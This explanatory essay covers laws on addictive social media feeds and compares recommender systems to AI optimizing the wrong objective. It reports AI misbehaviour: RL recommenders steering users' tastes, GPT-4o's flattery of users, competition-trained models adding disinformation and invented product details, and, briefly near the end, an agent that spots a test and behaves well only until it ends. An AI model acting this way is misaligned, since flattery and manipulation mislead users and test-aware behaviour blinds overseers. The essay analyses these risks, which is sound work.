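California's SB 976, which became law in September 2024, calls a feed addictive if it selects or orders other users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Posts from accounts the viewer follows are exempt. Companies need a parent's consent before giving an addictive feed to anyone they know is a minor. From 1 January 2027, the law also requires them to make a reasonable effort to find out who is a minor. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, has a very similar definition and also requires parental consent for notifications about such feeds between midnight and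 6 a.m.

Like the DSA's rule on profiling, both definitions depend on the data a feed uses rather than what it maximizes. A company could still show every teenager the state's most-watched videos, but it would need a parent's consent to recommend videos that a particular teenager was likely to rate five stars, even if those ratings helped the teenager avoid videos they would regret watching.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged SB 976 on free speech grounds. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications but not its restrictions on feeds. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court also declined to block the feed restrictions, reasoning that whether a feed expresses a company's own views depends on how that feed works. The court blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default and considered it too early to rule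 on the age checks. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules for applying it. She published draft rules in September 2025, so the law did not restrict any feeds that year.

### China's rules on algorithms

China's restrictions go further, at least on paper. Since 1 March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have banned companies from using algorithms that lead users of any age into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must also let people switch off personalised recommendations, and must register influential algorithms with the internet regulator. The maximum fine under these rules is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but officials have many other ways to pressure a company.

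There is little public evidence of compliance. In November 2024 the regulator began a campaign against addictive algorithms and feeds that keep showing people more of the same, so it evidently didn't think the 2022 rules had solved either problem.

For children, China relies more on time limits. In September 2021 ByteDance restricted under-14s on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to 40 minutes a day and closed the app to them overnight. For devices in "minors' mode", national guidelines from 2024 recommend default limits of an hour a day for under-16s and two hours for 16- and 17-year-olds. Parents can adjust these limits.

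The best data on such limits come from video games. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors' share of playing time fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021, after the government cut their allowance to three hours a week. These figures include only accounts registered to minors. China requires players to register under their real names, but a child using a grandparent's account still counts as an adult, so the government has trouble telling whether children obey. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of playing records and found no fall in heavy gaming after an earlier limit in 2019. The records didn't show players' ages, so they could have missed a fall among children.

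### Measures in Washington, London and Brussels

The US Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including compulsive use. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025, and that December a House subcommittee advanced a version without that requirement.

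Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to keep harmful material, such as posts encouraging self-harm, out of children's recommendations. Platforms can still rank the remaining posts by engagement. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted for a ban on social media for under-16s, and the government announced a consultation on one.

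The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would update consumer law to address addictive design and manipulative interfaces. The European Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. EU governments and the European Parliament must agree on any proposal before it can bind companies, and reaching agreement usually takes more than a year.

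### Speech, privacy and isolated teenagers

Opponents of Australia's age limit argue that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in the country's constitution. The High Court heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, on 3 and 4 November 2026, and adjourned without ruling. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the burden was "indirect and modest", since the law favours no viewpoint and children can still see some posts without an account.

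This reply works better for reading than for speaking, because a 15-year-old without an account can't post or organize a campaign. It also weakens the case for the ban, because the more children can see without an account, the less the ban protects them from the feed. A ranking rule restricts users' speech much less, because every post stays available and every user can still post.

Reddit also raised privacy concerns, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). A platform can't find all its 15-year-olds without checking some adults too. Estimating age from a face is least accurate close to 16, while bank records and identity documents are more reliable but reveal more personal information. eSafety found no widespread problem of platforms blocking people who were old enough, but the checks were easy to pass during the months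 its finding covered. If the checks were stricter, platforms would probably ask more adults for documents.

The objection about isolated teenagers is the hardest to assess. Members of eSafety's education council reported that their fears for vulnerable children over the summer break had not come true. This is only limited reassurance because schools see little of their pupils during the holidays and most children had kept their accounts. In eSafety's longer study, a small proportion of children found it harder to communicate or felt less connected to their peers, while others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online.

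Bursztyn and colleagues also found mixed effects. Teenagers who complied spent more quality time with family and friends but were more bored and found it harder to keep up with their friends. In the same survey project, 44% of teenagers thought those who complied were less popular, and only 5% thought they were more popular. A ban that most people ignore is hardest on the teenagers who obey it, because they leave while their friends stay. Better enforcement would reduce that harm for most of them, but not for a teenager whose only close friends are ones they met online.

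## How far recommender systems resemble maximizing AI agents

Lawmakers want to restrict feeds because of their effects on children and politics, while AI researchers study them for early evidence of what may happen when a more capable system maximizes the wrong objective.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known case for this comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A system can get more clicks by finding what people already like, or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so a click-maximizing system would tend to push users towards the extremes, even though nobody at the company intended it.

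*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) starts from a milder problem, which is that engagement leaves out much of what people value. Its authors, who came from universities and from companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, asked how a recommender could serve the values of its users and of society. This requires better ways to measure those values, as well as controls that people will actually use.

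### What happens to the things a target omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

They proved that if the machine's optimization settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If the machine stopped with an omitted attribute above its minimum, it could still get a higher score by giving up a little of that attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, so it wouldn't have finished optimizing.

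Their own example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy counts only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality. It leaves out diversity, which is about as costly to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is much harder. Suppose a chronological feed starts with little revenue and high well-being:

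| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy raises the true value at first, then lowers it. The proxy rises throughout, so a company that measures only the proxy gets no warning of the decline. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the true value by 12%.

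The loss is limited here because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found the conditions under which the loss has no limit. If the first unit of revenue uses up one unit of well-being, and each extra unit uses up twice as much as the one before, then five units of revenue use up 31 units of well-being and ten use up 1,023. After ten units, the proxy has risen by 10 while the true value has fallen by 1,013.

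The proposed remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always counts the attributes that add the most value for the resources they use. At the start of the example, those are revenue and engagement quality, so the designers chose well. Value is highest when all four attributes are equally worth raising, and the designers should then stop or choose a new target. Regular changes guarantee improvement if the machine wastes no resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from adjusting its objective. Facebook's engineers could edit their formula at any time, yet the company took about three years to cut the weight of the angry reaction from five likes to zero.

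The theorem doesn't establish how soon a real company passes the best point. When platforms removed clickbait, users eventually became more active, so at that stage quality and engagement could still rise together. The theorem applies fully only once a company has used up such easy improvements.

A proxy can also fail by rewarding a stage on the way to the goal, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000 points but is possible only about once every 1,000 steps, for an average of one point a step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 50 points for every step spent at an earlier stage, the machine scores best by staying there and never reaching the goal. A feed designed to count opening the app as a success in itself has a similar flaw, because people open the app to find something worthwhile.

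### Evidence that engagement differs from what users want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about the first ten posts the ranking algorithm had chosen for them and the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. A browser extension collected the ranked posts before the users could see them, and the survey mixed the two sets.

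The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users said they wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. Although the overall preference for the algorithm's posts was small, people in Twitter's long-running test saw about 38% fewer posts a day with a chronological feed.

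Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts that each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping posts by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced the hostility without showing users more posts from their own side.

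The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the third feed could draw on only about twenty posts per person. The audit is still strong evidence of a gap, because the same people judged both sets of posts.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company could create a gap between what users engage with and what they want, even if it cared only about their happiness. They compare the company to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips when the guest would have preferred to have it taken away. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) similarly argues that clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions, so ranking systems learn those reactions best.

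In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has a reflective side, which knows what the visit is worth, and an impulsive side, which sometimes keeps scrolling anyway:

value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here v is the value of a post and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, q is the chance that the user still wants more, and p is the chance that impulse alone leads them to the next one. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the extra scrolling.

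Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the user wants to see ten posts on average. The company then makes its posts harder to stop viewing:

| Chance of scrolling on impulse (p) | Posts viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

Any further increase in p makes the visit worth less than nothing, and the user quits. If p is all the company can change, engagement is highest where the user gains nothing. But the company could also have reached 20 posts by keeping p at zero and raising q to 0.95, which would have made the visit worth 20. The company can't tell from session length alone which of these it has done.

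In the model, users limit aggressive optimization by eventually leaving, but only after the company has used up the whole benefit of the visit. Users caught in a collective trap may stay even longer, because leaving on their own would be worse for them than staying.

### Whether ranking systems learn to steer people

None of this requires a system whose goal is to change people. A short-horizon system estimates how likely a person is to click on a post now. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a recommendation for its later effects.

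Suppose a football clip has a 10% chance of a click and a conspiracy video has a 5% chance. A system that maximizes immediate clicks would show the football clip. But if the conspiracy video also has a 1% chance of creating a new interest that leads to 50 more clicks, its expected total is 0.55 clicks, compared with 0.10 for the football clip. A system rewarded for long-term clicks could learn to show the conspiracy video.

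In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a system can learn to follow. A recommender has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise its score, but that incentive stays hidden if training never links the system's choices to their later effects.

Krueger and colleagues found that an extra layer of selection can reveal an incentive to increase later rewards, even when training rewards only immediate results. In one test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Defecting earned more in the current round, while cooperating earned more in the next. Training rewarded only the current round, so the program should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the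 worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs learned to cooperate, although the reward for each round was the same as before.

In a simulation of a news recommender, this kind of selection improved predictions faster but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations always change users to some extent, it shows how selection can increase such changes but not whether real feeds cause them.

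Companies also use A/B tests to select among versions of a recommender, keeping those that raise use over a week or two. A version can raise use by changing people's habits, so a system that ranks items for short-term engagement can still steer its users. But companies test relatively few versions, and two weeks is a short time for a change in someone's tastes to increase use.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two kinds of system on simulated users whose tastes could change. Each system received one score for engagement and another for how well its recommendations suited the users' original tastes:

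| System | Engagement | Fit with original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% and changed users' tastes so much that its recommendations would have been worthless to them at the start. The penalty prevented most of this change but reduced engagement by 30%, and few companies would give up that much voluntarily while their rivals kept it. The short-horizon system also changed users' tastes, though less.

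Carroll and colleagues made some tastes more predictable than others in their simulation, so steering users was bound to be rewarded. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The reinforcement learning that YouTube has described optimized for outcomes only hours ahead, too short a time for a slow change in someone's politics to be rewarded. In the bot experiment, YouTube's recommendations were less partisan than people's own choices. Russell's mechanism is possible, but there is no good evidence that it has operated on a large platform.

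Feeds can still change people without any such mechanism. X's algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and a short-horizon system could have this effect just because the activists' posts drew more replies.

### Language models trained to please

Companies train chatbots partly on users' reactions, so the same gap can appear in what a model writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the clearest case. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT then used, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

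The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but users in the A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

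When about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. YouTube had made a similar change to its video rankings years earlier. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that this may not be enough, because companies usually measure long-term satisfaction by whether people keep using the product, and people can keep using something that is bad for them.

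El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models compete for an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model simulated 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning messages.

After training, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained version's. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one post about a bombing, the trained model reported 80 deaths when the source gave at least 78. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while the win rate rose.

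El and Zou's headline results exaggerate how closely gains and harms are linked. For elections, they pair figures from two different models, a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama and a 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. The audiences were also mostly simulated, although real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

Qwen's results give a rough idea of the penalty needed to deter this kind of training. For every hundred posts, the trained model won about 7.5 more contests and produced about three more false posts. If each win were worth a dollar, a company would gain from the training unless it expected to pay at least $2.40 per additional false post.

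Sycophancy remained common in 2026. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that sycophancy is a predictable result when the people rating answers reward agreement. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in 500 scenarios and found that 94% of sycophantic failures came after the first reply. A company that judged only first replies would miss nearly all of these failures, much as a two-week A/B test misses a feed's slow effects.

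Users don't always keep rewarding flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed it stopped talking to the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Many believed that companies had made chatbots sycophantic to keep people using them, but their beliefs are poor evidence of what companies intended. In the focus groups described in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who recognized the flattery were still drawn to it. One participant wished the chatbot "would fight with me a little bit more."

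### Where the comparison fails

People set a feed's ranking weights and can change them in a day, so a company can often answer a complaint by editing one. A language model has no single number that controls flattery. OpenAI could undo its update quickly because it still had the old version, but other corrections can have side effects. In *FIGS*, an instruction to be factual reduced sycophancy in all eight models but made seven of them more likely to withhold support from people who needed it. If a court ordered a change that no quick fix could deliver, the company might have to retrain or withdraw the model. That would cost far more than changing a ranking weight, so such an order would be more likely to have a serious effect on the company.

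Penalties are more likely for harmful actions by AI agents than for harmful rankings by recommender systems. An agent can spend money, delete files or break into a computer without anyone approving each step, while a feed orders posts and leaves a person to decide what to do next. An agent's victim can point to a particular act and loss, whereas K.G.M. had to persuade a jury that years of scrolling had contributed to her depression. Section 230 would probably also give the company behind an agent less protection, since the law covers what other people post.

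Detection could be harder with AI agents, however. A ranking formula can't conceal its effects or stop engineers from editing it, but an agent that recognizes a test could behave well until the test is over. Regulators would then have less evidence, and penalties would be less likely. Feeds offer little experience of this problem because the resistance to changing them came from people. Zuckerberg, for example, was unwilling to launch a fix for false and divisive posts if it materially reduced Facebook's engagement measure.

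The harm from feeds is also slow and spread over many people, which is partly why no jury penalized addictive design until 2026. If an AI agent deleted a customer's records, the customer could cancel the contract and sue within days, so penalties are more likely to deter that kind of accident than the harm from feeds. But flattery by an agent and emotional dependence on one build up over many conversations and may be as hard to prove as the effects of a feed, so penalties are no more likely to deter them.

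Network effects protect Instagram, because people who leave it lose touch with friends who stay. People can switch chatbots without persuading anyone else to switch, so a chatbot company that loses its users' trust could lose revenue much faster than Instagram would. But easy switching discourages only the faults that customers dislike. If people prefer flattery, they can just as easily switch to a more flattering chatbot.

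A business that pays for an agent has good reason to check its work and will stop paying if the agent makes expensive mistakes. It has much less reason to object when the mistakes help the business and hurt someone else. In El and Zou's sales test, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. That invented detail would help the seller and hurt the shopper, so any penalty would have to come from consumer law or from shoppers who noticed.
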